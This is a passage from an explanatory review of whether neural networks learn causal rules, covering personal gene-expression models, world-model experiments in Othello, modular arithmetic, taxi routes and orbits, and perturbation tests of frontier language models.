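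Two other groups reached similar accuracy with different methods. Rastogi and colleagues fine-tuned Enformer on pairs of people from the 421 Geuvadis donors, training it to predict the difference in their expression. On new people at genes seen in training, the average correlation was 0.28, compared with 0.06 for the original Enformer and 0.23 for a version trained on one person at a time. Spiro and colleagues built a much smaller network, SAGE-net, for brain tissue. It takes the reference sequence and a person's two copies as input, and separately predicts the gene's average expression and the person's deviation from that average. At 734 genes seen in training, it performed about as well as PrediXcan on new people from both ROSMAP and GTEx.

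PrediXcan matches these networks' accuracy on new people, although its equations contain no DNA sequence. Such accuracy therefore cannot show that a network has learned how sequence controls expression.

There is also direct evidence that the networks work much as the equations do. Rastogi and colleagues replaced their network with a weighted sum of the variants each person carries, taking the weights from virtual edits, and the sum predicted expression almost as well. Common variants contributed most of the predictive power in both their network and SAGE-net, even though one reason for using sequence models is that they can evaluate rare variants. Retraining on 50 Europeans improved Li and colleagues' networks less when the test subjects were Yoruba. The shortfall tended to be larger at genes where the two populations differ more in which variants people inherit together, as one would expect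 if the networks relied partly on variants that don't affect expression themselves but are inherited with ones that do.

Still, the retrained networks do more than reproduce linear models. Variformer identified fine-mapped eQTLs with an auROC of 0.737, compared with 0.707 for a linear method and 0.611 for Enformer. The variants that drove predictions in Rastogi and colleagues' retrained networks were also more likely to lie at transcription factor binding sites than those that drove the linear methods' predictions. This advantage disappeared when Rastogi and colleagues started from random weights instead of Enformer's, so it must come from the original training on the reference genome. Retraining seems to combine what Enformer had already learned about regulatory DNA with associations from the cohort.

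### New genes

Four groups tested whether retraining helped at genes that it had not included.

| Study | Data used for retraining | Unseen genes and test subjects | Result at unseen genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drusinsky and colleagues | 301 genes, about 540 people | 100 genes, new people | About the same as Enformer |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 400 genes, 327 people for each | 670 genes, 421 mostly familiar people | The same as Enformer or slightly worse |
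| Spiro and colleagues | 734 genes, 689 people | 116 genes, new people | No generalisation |
| Li and colleagues | 200 genes, 50 people | 287 genes, 100 new people | No reliable prediction |

Low heritability cannot explain the Variformer result, because Drusinsky and colleagues chose test genes for which a linear equation explained at least 10% of the variance. Networks trained directly on those genes did much better than the one trained on other genes. They then increased the training set to 11,429 genes, which took a week on eight processors, but accuracy on unseen genes did not improve. Longer input sequences didn't help either, nor did using accuracy on unseen genes to choose when to stop training. They trained only one network on the larger set because the run took too much computation to repeat.

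Rastogi and colleagues' test was easier in one respect, because the training data included most of the same people at other genes, but retraining still brought no improvement. At individual genes, the correlations for the original and retrained networks were more similar in strength than in direction. Huang and colleagues had found the same pattern among models trained only on the reference genome.

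Spiro and colleagues enlarged SAGE-net's training set in steps from 734 genes to 3,675 and measured accuracy on the same 734 genes each time. Accuracy on those genes fell as the training set grew, even when they made the network larger. If SAGE-net had been learning rules shared across genes, its accuracy should have improved, because each added gene would have provided more evidence about those rules. It looks as if SAGE-net was learning something separate for each gene, and what it learned for one interfered with what it learned for others.

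Retraining also made SAGE-net worse at ranking genes. Its cross-gene score on unseen genes dropped with each pass through the personal data and ended below that of the version trained only on the reference genome. This forgetting is probably not the main reason for the failure at new genes, though. Rastogi and colleagues' network lost little of its original ability, and when they mixed Enformer's original training data into the retraining to prevent any loss, predictions for unseen genes still did not improve.

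Genomic language models have the same difficulty. *Assessing large-scale genomic language models in predicting personal gene expression*, a preprint from July 2025, reports that after training on individuals' data, models such as Evo 2 predicted expression better for genes seen in training but still could not predict how it differs between people for held-out genes. The 2026 study by Li and colleagues appears to be a later version of this work, so the two should count as one result. Li and colleagues ran AlphaGenome as released because its weights were not yet public, so neither the study nor the preprint shows how well a retrained AlphaGenome would do.

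They also varied the number of people in the training data for Caduceus, one of the language models, from 50 to 250. As the number grew, accuracy rose with diminishing returns for genes in the training data but stayed close to zero for other genes.

### VariantFormer and GenVarFormer

Broader claims have been made for two models with similar names. One of them, VariantFormer, has 1.2 billion adjustable weights. Biohub, a biomedical research organisation, developed it and trained it on 21,004 samples from 2,330 people. According to the review *Transformer models in genomics*, one part of the network encodes regulatory elements and another combines them with a gene's sequence.

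The preprint *VariantFormer* reports that the model generalises better than earlier ones to unfamiliar contexts such as cancer cell lines and different ancestries, but it does not list unseen genes among them. Biohub's *Genomics research for all* gives correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 in the cancer lines, compared with 0.55 to 0.75 for other DNA models. Because there is one figure per cell line, these appear to be correlations across genes. A model that had learned each gene's usual expression level from thousands of samples could score highly on such a test without predicting what any mutation does. For differences between individuals at protein-coding genes, Biohub reports much smaller gains of 2.2% over methods based on lists of variants and 3.9% over Enformer.

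Biohub also describes a virtual editing test on *APOE*, a gene whose ε4 version raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and whose ε2 version lowers it. Inserting each version into patients' genomes moved their predicted risk in the right direction. This is a weak test of gene regulation because the two versions encode different proteins. Their association with the disease is also strong enough for a model to learn from patient data without representing how either version acts.

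*GenVarFormer* (Laub, Armand and colleagues, 2025) does make a claim about unseen genes, and its test split supports the claim as stated. The study used acquired mutations, not inherited variants, from 864 breast tumours, and held whole chromosomes and some of the tumours out of training. For new genes in new tumours, the model's average correlation across tumours was 0.219, compared with 0.004 for Borzoi and 0.075 for a baseline that used each gene's average expression in the tumour's subtype.

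This is the only positive result among these studies for gene expression across both new genes and new samples, but the model may not have learned what the mutations do. Tumours often gain or lose large pieces of chromosomes, and extra copies of a gene usually raise its expression. For each mutation within about 8 million letters of a gene, GenVarFormer receives the fraction of sequencing reads that carry it. That fraction changes when the tumour gains or loses copies of the surrounding DNA. A network could therefore learn to estimate copy number and predict expression at any gene, using the mutations only as markers. Accuracy roughly doubled when the total window grew from about 500,000 letters to 16 million, which copy number could explain as well as distant regulation could.

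Laub and colleagues used copy number as a comparison when they predicted clinical outcomes, but not when they predicted expression. Changing the letters of a mutation while keeping its position and read fraction the same would help separate the two explanations.

### How *GSTM3* changed direction

Enformer and the version of SAGE-net trained only on the reference genome both ranked people's expression of *GSTM3* backwards. After training on personal genomes, SAGE-net predicted their expression correctly.

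Spiro and colleagues then made virtual edits to the sequence around the variant that fine-mapping had identified as causal. The retrained network had become sensitive to a short sequence there that matches the motif of HLF, a transcription factor. The motif lowers the network's predicted expression, so the variant, which disrupts the motif, raises it. Neither Enformer nor the earlier SAGE-net had been sensitive to this pattern.

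The mechanism is plausible, and a linear equation could not have suggested it. But *GSTM3* is on chromosome 1, which Spiro and colleagues used for training, so the training data included how expression varied with this variant in hundreds of people. A convolutional network has no list of positions in which to store a variant's effect, so it can respond to one variant and not to others only by recognising the letters around it. Virtual edits would then show sensitivity to those letters whether or not a protein binds there. The match to a known motif makes real binding more likely. However, if the network had learned a general rule about HLF, it should also predict the effect of a variant that breaks the same motif near a gene outside its training data, and SAGE-net's overall results give little reason to expect that.

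### DNA methylation at unseen regions

The same network, SAGE-net, did generalise when Spiro and colleagues trained it to predict DNA methylation instead. Methylation is the attachment of small chemical tags to DNA, which helps control whether nearby genes are active. They had methylation data from the brain tissue of 634 people and trained the network on DNA windows of 10,000 letters.

When the network was trained on the reference genome, its predictions correlated with measured methylation at 0.82 across regions, but it often got the direction of differences between people wrong. Retraining on personal genomes greatly improved accuracy at regions used in training. As the number of training regions increased towards 100,000, some of that improvement was lost, but accuracy at 339 unseen regions rose. With 100,000 regions, the retrained network predicted significantly better than the reference-trained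 one for new people at unseen regions (P ≈ 0.0005).

A P-value doesn't measure the size of a gain, and Spiro and colleagues cautiously describe the result as a sign that models can begin to capture subtle patterns. Still, accuracy fell at familiar regions and rose at unseen ones, as one would expect if the network could no longer treat each region separately and had to rely more on shared rules.

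Expression models may not have reached that point because there are too few genes to train on. Spiro and colleagues counted 19,805 protein-coding genes in their data, far fewer than 100,000. Methylation may also be easier to predict because it depends more directly on nearby DNA letters, whereas a cell's RNA level also reflects distant enhancers and how quickly the RNA decays. Drusinsky and colleagues mention a network trained on personal genomes to predict where RNA copying starts, which is another local signal. Its developers reported better predictions for unseen variants.

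### Missing biology, the training objective or too little variety?

One proposed reason for the failure at unseen genes is that DNA sequence leaves out too much of what determines expression. Nagai and colleagues point out that the state of the cell affects gene activity, but most models don't include it as an input. Li and colleagues tested this by adding measurements of how open each person's DNA was to the inputs of their Caduceus-based network. At unseen genes, the network's average correlation across 44 new people rose from −0.003 to 0.129. The number of these genes with a positive correlation rose from 146 of 287, about what chance would give, to 199.

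The openness measurements seem to account for nearly all of this gain, since summing openness around each gene, without a network, did just as well. Missing biological information cannot explain why the networks do worse than linear equations at the same genes, because the equations also use only DNA.

The training objective is another possible explanation. Comparing people directly improved predictions at familiar genes, but no version of the penalty that these groups tried improved them at unseen genes. This is not surprising, because a network can satisfy any of these penalties by learning a few predictive variants per gene. With 300 genes and five variants each, it would need to learn only 1,500 separate effects, and the penalties give it no incentive to learn a general rule instead. Rastogi and colleagues froze most of Enformer, letting only its final layers change, and lost little accuracy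 at familiar genes. Retraining may therefore leave what the network has already learned about regulatory DNA largely unchanged.

A different training objective might help more. AlphaGenome's second training stage, called distillation, trains the network on mutated sequences to reproduce earlier networks' predictions. Avsec and colleagues tested variant effects with the distilled network, which matched or beat the strongest available models in 25 of 26 tests, although its longer input and finer resolution may also have helped. But distillation can't correct an error that all the earlier networks share.

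Nagai and colleagues mostly blame the training data, not the models' design or size. Human genomes are too similar, and people inherit many of their differences together. The 706 common variants around *GSTM3*, for example, are about 0.1% of the single-letter edits that Enformer's window allows. Sequencing more people mostly provides more copies of the same variants, which explains why larger cohorts help with familiar genes but not new ones. Nagai and colleagues argue that models need measurements of deliberate edits instead.

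The evidence for this remedy is mixed. Rastogi and colleagues added reporter-assay data on more than 200,000 variants to their retraining and saw no improvement, either for genes used in training or for unseen genes. The assay tested fragments of only 200 letters, outside their natural place in the genome. It also had its own output layers in the network, so what the network learned from the assay may not have influenced its predictions for people. Drusinsky and colleagues suggest that training on 11,000 genes did not help because nearby variants have little effect on most of them, which leaves far fewer genes for a model to learn from.

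Results are more encouraging for RNA splicing, in which the cell cuts some pieces out of a newly copied RNA and joins the rest. *BEND 2.0* (Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) used measurements of how 590,104 mutations in 466 genes changed which pieces the cell kept. A network trained only on these measurements predicted the effects of mutations in held-out genes with an average within-gene rank correlation of 0.488. A linear layer on top of AlphaGenome reached 0.650, slightly better than AlphaGenome's own output at 0.621.

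A network trained on measurements of edits can therefore learn rules that work at new genes. Splicing is a favourable case because many of its signals are short and close to where the cell cuts the RNA. For gene expression, Nagai and colleagues note that such dense editing is still feasible only at individual regions or small sets of them, whereas genome-wide assays measure most of the genome in a single version.

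## Experiments in artificial worlds with known rules

Nobody can measure the effect of every possible edit to a genome. In a board game or a simulated solar system, researchers know the rules exactly, so they can work out the effect of any change. They can generate as much training data as they like, compare what a network has learned with the truth, and test the network in situations absent from that data. They can also exclude the noisy measurements and unmeasured causes that complicate the genomic results.

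The state of an artificial world is everything that determines what can happen next, such as the positions of the discs on a board. A network has a world model to the extent that it keeps track of the state and applies the rules that change it. Most of the networks in these experiments are transformers, the design used in large language models, and most learn only to predict the next item in a sequence.

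### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no board and no rules. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so the network had not simply memorised games.

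They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the network was untrained. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the team also edited the activations until the probe's output showed one disc changed, then let the network finish its prediction. The network's top moves differed from the legal moves on the altered board by 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, which is hard to explain unless the network computes its moves from something like an internal board.

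*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports a simpler encoding, in which the network labels discs "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than black or white. With those labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, and adding one vector to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board. Late in a game, however, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. It may use a simpler rule at that stage, since most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves.

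Later checks have mostly supported the finding. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with a baseline that uses where players placed discs but ignores flips. Its figures imply that this baseline gets about 80% of black and white squares right, so much of a probe's high accuracy can come from disc placement alone. But the probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap between a similar baseline and perfect accuracy.

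*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on the same game. After training on all the random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but the rate was 3% to 6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. The models' internal representations also closely resembled one another. This similarity is weaker evidence than the edits, because two networks can share a bias, as the DNA language models did with transposable elements.

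A network can represent the Othello board accurately without using one tidy procedure to compute it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites an analysis that found the Othello network's world model to be fragmented. Some researchers describe it as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules that each cover a few situations. Under the behavioural standard used for DNA models, a network with such a collection of rules counts as having learned the mechanism if it gives the right answer after an edit.

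### Addition as rotation

The clearest case of a network learning a general rule comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With 113 numbers, 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on such sums in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The networks first memorised the training examples and only much later began to solve new sums, a delayed jump known as grokking.

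The researchers worked out the algorithm from the weights and activations. The network turns each number *a* into a few angles, 2π*ka*/113 for several whole numbers *k*, and represents each angle by its cosine and sine. It then combines the two inputs using identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

This gives the angle for *a* + *b*. The score for each candidate answer *c* is a sum of terms of the form cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). When *c* is correct, every cosine equals 1, so the score is highest. The researchers confirmed this account by deleting parts of the computation and observing the effect. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the components that perform this computation formed before performance on new sums suddenly improved, so for a time the test score did not show that the network was acquiring a general rule.

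Researchers have since argued about how universal this algorithm is. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) recounts a claim that networks learn one of two distinct circuits, nicknamed Clock and Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that networks with different architectures and training runs all implement approximate versions of a single, more abstract method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. In both accounts, the networks compute sums by a general rule.

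The solution for modular multiplication seemed messier, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced this to the way researchers had analyzed it. If the modulus is prime, every number except zero is a power of a single base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. With a modulus of 7 and a base of 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier analyses had looked for patterns suited to adding the numbers themselves. When the paper looked for patterns suited to adding exponents, the network's solution was as orderly as the one for addition. A network can therefore look like a collection of special cases because the analyst has chosen the wrong description.

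### A map of Manhattan

Legal moves are weaker evidence of a world model than they seem. In a hypothetical game, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and any column that is not full is a legal choice. A program that picks columns at random will choose legally in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of anything.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use this example to argue for stricter tests. They trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route listed a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. The three data sets contained shortest routes, shortest routes with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and random walks. For all three, nearly 100% of the predicted next turns were legal, and 96% to 99% of complete routes were valid.

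Their stricter tests check two properties. The first, which they call compression, is that a network that tracks the state should treat two routes alike if they reach the same intersection with the same destination, since the driver then has the same options. To test this, the researchers sampled 30 continuations that were plausible under the network's predictions after one route and checked that every turn in them also had a probability above 1% after the other. A single turn that didn't meet this threshold counted as a failure.

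The network should also treat routes to different states differently, a property they call distinction. To test this on a pair of routes, they listed the shortest continuations that are possible from the intersection where the first route ends but not from the one where the second ends. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. They ran the same tests on the Othello network and on a version trained on human championship games.

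| Training data | Training sequences | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid sequences with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Taxi, routes altered for traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Taxi, random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | about 112,000 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 20 million | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

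For the last column, the researchers sometimes forced a detour by replacing the network's chosen move with a random legal one, then let it continue. With detours at 10% of turns, the network trained on shortest routes almost never completed a valid route. The network trained on random walks still completed valid routes 74% of the time when three-quarters of its turns were detours.

The Othello network trained on championship games was just as fragile. All its games were valid without detours, but the share of valid games fell to 66% when random detours occurred at 1% of moves, and to 5% when they occurred at 10%. At the 1% rate, fewer than half of 60-move games would contain any detour, so a single detour was usually enough to make the network produce an invalid game.

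Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes that the random-walk network generated. Their procedure used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when the network made an impossible turn. The resulting map had many streets with impossible orientations and many flyovers across other streets. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

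### Getting lost with a good map

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later examined the activations of the same random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. They found a distinct pattern of activity for almost every intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. When they injected the pattern for one intersection and fed in a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%. When they shifted the taxi's encoded position to a point beside its destination, the network produced the correct final turn at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, although a single success is a lenient criterion.

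The network makes errors because it loses track of the taxi's position. It stores patterns for thousands of intersections in a small space, so they overlap and interfere with each other. On a familiar kind of journey, the pattern for the true position is strong enough to outweigh the others. When the taxi has already made 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination, that pattern weakens, and the pattern for a wrong intersection can become stronger. These situations made up 0.1% of cases in ordinary data but 5.4% in the test used to reconstruct the map. Removing the interference reduced the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of error.

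Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes for compression. Of these, 94 failed, although the network had located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes in every pair. Keeping the routes fixed and moving the destination further away cut the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167. A low score on the earlier compression tests can therefore reflect a difficult journey ahead rather than confusion about the present state. The comparison map with random errors did not settle the question either, because it spread errors evenly, while the network's errors cluster in unfamiliar situations.

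The network is still partly at fault, because a passenger depends on its turns, not its activations. Getting 77% of streets right also falls short of a complete map, and the repairs work only because the researchers know the taxi's true position. Their detailed error analysis covers only the random-walk network, and the networks trained on shortest routes did far worse on every strict test. Still, the original conclusion was too strong for the random-walk network, which had learned most of the map but failed to use it reliably.

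### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

A network can also predict well using a rule that is not the causal one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted planets' next positions with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.9999.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because planets move little between observations. Judging by the paper's reported errors, predicting no movement would give an R² of about 0.998. But the network also predicted well by harder standards. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming no movement.

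The researchers tested whether the model had learned gravity by fine-tuning it to output the force on each planet in our solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions, searching for the formula that fit them best. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search found the correct law for all five samples when it was applied to the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses and positions.

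The paper interprets the five formulas as a sign that the network applies different laws to different samples. The formulas may show only that the network's predictions were poor, since a formula search on inaccurate numbers can return almost anything. Missing information about mass may also explain part of the failure, because a planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. It cannot explain the whole failure, however, because in the test on our solar system the researchers rescaled the forces for each orbit, which removes the effect of mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and again got a wrong law, *m*₁/*e*ʳ.

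### How the inductive bias probe works

The force test is an instance of a broader method, the inductive bias probe. A few examples never determine a rule, so a network's predictions for new cases depend on its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of rule it tends to learn. The probe checks whether those rules are based on the true state.

Vafa and colleagues gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and built 100 small data sets, each with 100 labelled move sequences. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each and compared the copies' predictions for new sequences. A copy should give two sequences the same label if they lead to the same board, and the labels should often differ if they lead to different boards. Each property has its own score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

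The transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on millions of games brought no benefit by this measure. Training did help on other tasks that depend on the board. After fine-tuning, the trained network identified the colour with more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one.

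The random labels may explain the contradiction. A network that represents the board square by square tends to give similar boards similar labels, and the probe counts this as a failure to distinguish the boards. A low score therefore shows that the network does not readily learn arbitrary functions of the whole board from 100 examples. The network could still represent the board, and the editing experiments suggest that it does.

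The probe showed that networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network, which represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways. That network still had a nearly complete map, and the grouping made it less harmful when the network mistook one intersection for another.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

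In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why the original network did not learn the law of gravity. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, which made it hard to compute a distance, let alone a force. They switched to continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to keep small errors from building up.

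The network's predictions improved, but what it learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100, its activations encoded the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. The longer history led to a model like Kepler's, which described the shape of orbits, and the shorter one to a model like Newton's, which explained them.

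A standard approximation shows why two positions favour the force:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The network already has both positions, so the acceleration is the only thing left to compute, and gravity determines it.

The ellipse-fitting network made more accurate long-range predictions, so selecting by score would have favored the less causal model. The two networks' predictions would probably differ if a collision knocked a planet off course. Positions from before the collision would distort the predictions of a network that fits one ellipse to the whole path, but a network that computes the force from the latest positions could become accurate again within a few steps.

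Liu and colleagues' world was simpler than the original because every system had the same central mass, so their network never had to learn how force depends on mass. They also probed the activations without editing them, which showed that the activations encode the force but not whether the network uses it.

### Variety, training objective and size

The taxi networks give the best evidence on why some networks succeed and others fail. The network trained on routes altered for traffic had more than ten times as many examples and about 17 times as many weights as the one trained on shortest routes, yet it did no better on the strict tests. The random-walk network did far better, with the same number of weights as the traffic network and three times as many examples. The most likely reason is that its routes were more varied. A random move also resembles an experiment, because no strategy determines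 it. Richens and Everitt's theorem links causal knowledge to good performance under interventions.

The Othello comparison is harder to interpret, because the random games also outnumbered the championship games by more than 100 to one. Yuan and Søgaard's results suggest that quantity matters as well as variety. After training on 200,000 random games, their GPT-2 model still made illegal moves 14% of the time.

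A reference genome is more like the shortest routes than the random walks, because it consists of sequences that evolution has kept. A mutation in those sequences is like a detour.

The training objective also matters. A transformer has access to every earlier item, so it can learn to predict the next one without condensing the past into a single state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, therefore also train the network to predict its own next internal state. They prove that if it does this and predicts the next item perfectly, its internal state must contain everything in the past that is relevant to the future. They report more compact representations and better planning. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several items at once improved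 compression on the taxi routes, and that a further change to the training made the network more robust to detours.

Model size seems to matter less than either. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites evidence that board representations appear even in single-layer networks and become stronger with depth. Yuan and Søgaard found that larger models made fewer illegal moves after training on the same 20,000 games. A larger network can make better use of its data, but the taxi results suggest it cannot make up for situations missing from the data.

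### What small networks cannot show about frontier models

These networks started from random weights and learned from one kind of sequence. Frontier models, the most capable general AI systems, train on text that states Newton's law, explains the rules of Othello and reports the results of many experiments. They can also reason in steps or write a simulation. A small transformer's failure to infer gravity from orbits is therefore weak evidence about whether a frontier model can use the law.

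It is also unclear how much broad training helps with an unfamiliar world. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, models pretrained on ordinary text often did worse at Othello than the same models trained from scratch. After training on 2,000 random games, GPT-2's illegal-move rate was 74% with pretraining and 49% without it. But those models are small and old by current standards, and they were not given the rules.

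The successes are just as hard to extend. An Othello board has 64 squares, each empty, black or white, and the moves so far completely determine its state. Researchers could find that state inside the network because they knew exactly what to look for. For a model that gives medical or economic advice, nobody has a complete list of the relevant states, and much of what determines the outcome never appears in the model's input.

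## Tests of frontier language models and agents

Researchers can test a frontier language model without a complete list of what it should keep track of. They take a problem the model solves, make a change with a known effect on the correct answer, and check whether the model's answer is still right. Geneticists test DNA models in much the same way, by editing the sequence. Newer language models do far better on the best-known tests of this kind, so the dates of the results matter.

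### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

GSM8K is a popular collection of school maths problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

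The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 75 | 28 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The kiwi error fits that view. Nearly every number in an ordinary school problem matters, so using all of them is a shortcut that works until a problem includes an irrelevant number. The irrelevant clause is like a genetic variant with no effect on expression, and the models treated it as if it had an effect. Some of the problems are ambiguous, though. One asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan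 to donate" a few of each, and a careful person might also wonder whether to exclude the donated ones.

The evidence from changing the names and numbers in questions is weaker. A score of 85% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so a drop of a few points could be chance. All the models also answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly all the models would appear to decline.

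Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this part of the study on 20 open-weight models. After accounting for some templates being harder than others, they found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the significance in half of the remaining cases. With so few original problems, a real drop of a few points could still go undetected. The re-analysis left out the irrelevant clauses, which had caused the largest drops.

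Later models seem to cope better with irrelevant material. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini was the only model whose performance collapsed when the same 100 problems contained distracting context. But the problems are now public, and newer models may have trained on them. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), which tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on GSM-Symbolic, warns that the dataset was released before that model's training cutoff.

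On harder problems, the results vary by model. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) describes 13 ways of rewriting problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Open-weight models also lost a lot of accuracy, and some scored zero on certain kinds of rewriting. All the models did fairly well when the rewriting replaced words but kept the layout. The large losses came mostly from distorted syntax and unusual visual arrangements of the text, so the models may have had more trouble reading the problems than doing the mathematics.

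### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested four models on 11 tasks under both the usual rules and altered ones. For example, 35 + 47 is 82 in ordinary arithmetic, but the same digits add up to 83 in base 9, where a column carries over at nine instead of ten. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

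A model might fail such a task because it misunderstood the new rule, so each task came with a simpler comprehension check. For base 9, the model had to give the number that follows a given one. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but did substantially worse under the altered rules. In arithmetic, some models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

How common a rule is in ordinary text also seemed to affect accuracy. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. In a logic task, they were more accurate when more of the premises were true in the real world, although this doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows from them. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic but didn't close it.

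Recall doesn't fully explain the models' performance. They beat chance on most of the altered tasks, and models that did well under the usual rules tended to do well under the altered ones. Wu and colleagues therefore describe reasoning and reciting as ends of a continuum. They also concede that some altered tasks may be harder. Base 11 has one more digit than base 10, and a musician asked for a note in an unusual key may have to find it in the familiar key and then convert it.

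These models date from 2023. Base-9 addition would be a poor test today because a current agent can convert the numbers with a few lines of code. Comparing results under usual and altered rules is still useful for tasks that are harder to solve with a program.

### Causal questions in words

Two benchmarks from 2023 test causal inference directly, which arithmetic problems can't do because arithmetic has rules but no causes. In both, the model reads a description of a situation and has to answer what follows from it.

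CLadder, by Jin, Chen and colleagues, has about 10,000 questions covering association, intervention and counterfactuals, the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. A program computes each correct answer from a causal network. A similar question, with invented numbers, is whether a drug helps patients at a hospital where half are severely ill. The drug goes to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it. Among mild cases, 90% recover with it and 80% without.

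Patients who took the drug recovered less often, because most of them were severely ill:

- with the drug: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%
- without the drug: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80% = 72%

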